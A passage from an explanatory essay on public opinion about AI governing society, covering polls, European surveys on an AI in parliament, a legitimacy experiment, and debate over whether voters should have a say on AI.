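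| Pew, June 2025 | 5,023 American adults | Whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited | 50% more concerned, 10% more excited |
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 2,000 American adults | When, if ever, developers should build superhuman AI | 64% said not until it is proven safe and controllable, or never |
| NBC News, reported March 2026 | 1,000 American voters | Their general view of AI | 26% positive |

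Support in the European surveys doubled in two years, but this doesn't show that Europeans changed their minds, because the surveys covered partly different countries and asked different questions. The later question offered fewer politicians, which many people like, so a Spaniard angry with parliament could say yes without thinking much about AI. In Spain 66% were in favour, while in Britain 69% were against. The AI would also have sat beside human members, who could presumably outvote it, whereas the earlier question didn't mention any check on its decisions.

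An experiment gives better evidence that such details matter. Starke and Lünich (2020), in *Artificial intelligence for political decision-making in the European Union*, asked 572 people to judge decisions made by politicians alone, by AI alone or by both together. People thought politicians alone gave citizens the most say. They rated the procedures and results of joint decisions about as highly as those of politicians alone, but tended to see decisions by AI alone as illegitimate.

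The American polls are less relevant than they look. Someone can dislike AI because of electricity prices or fake videos and have no view about whether it should govern. The Future of Life Institute's 64% also combines people who would never allow superhuman AI with people who would allow it once it was safe, and Adelstein could belong to the second group. None of the five surveys asked people whether they would accept rule by an AI if they had strong evidence that it was aligned, or whether their answer would change if they could never remove it.

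Some people think the public shouldn't decide at all. In a CBS interview in November 2025, Anderson Cooper asked Amodei who had elected him and Altman, and Amodei answered, "No one. Honestly, no one." CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* reports that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies making decisions about AI. The clip spread again a year later, and *Should Voters Get a Say on AI?* (2026), on the conservative site Townhall, replied that a society that voted on every invention would stop inventing. It argues that customers already vote for AI by using it, even when they tell pollsters they don't like it.

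That argument works fairly well for a chatbot, which a customer can stop using. It is weaker for the pump company, because its customers chose a faster reply and a lower price without choosing who would run the economy.
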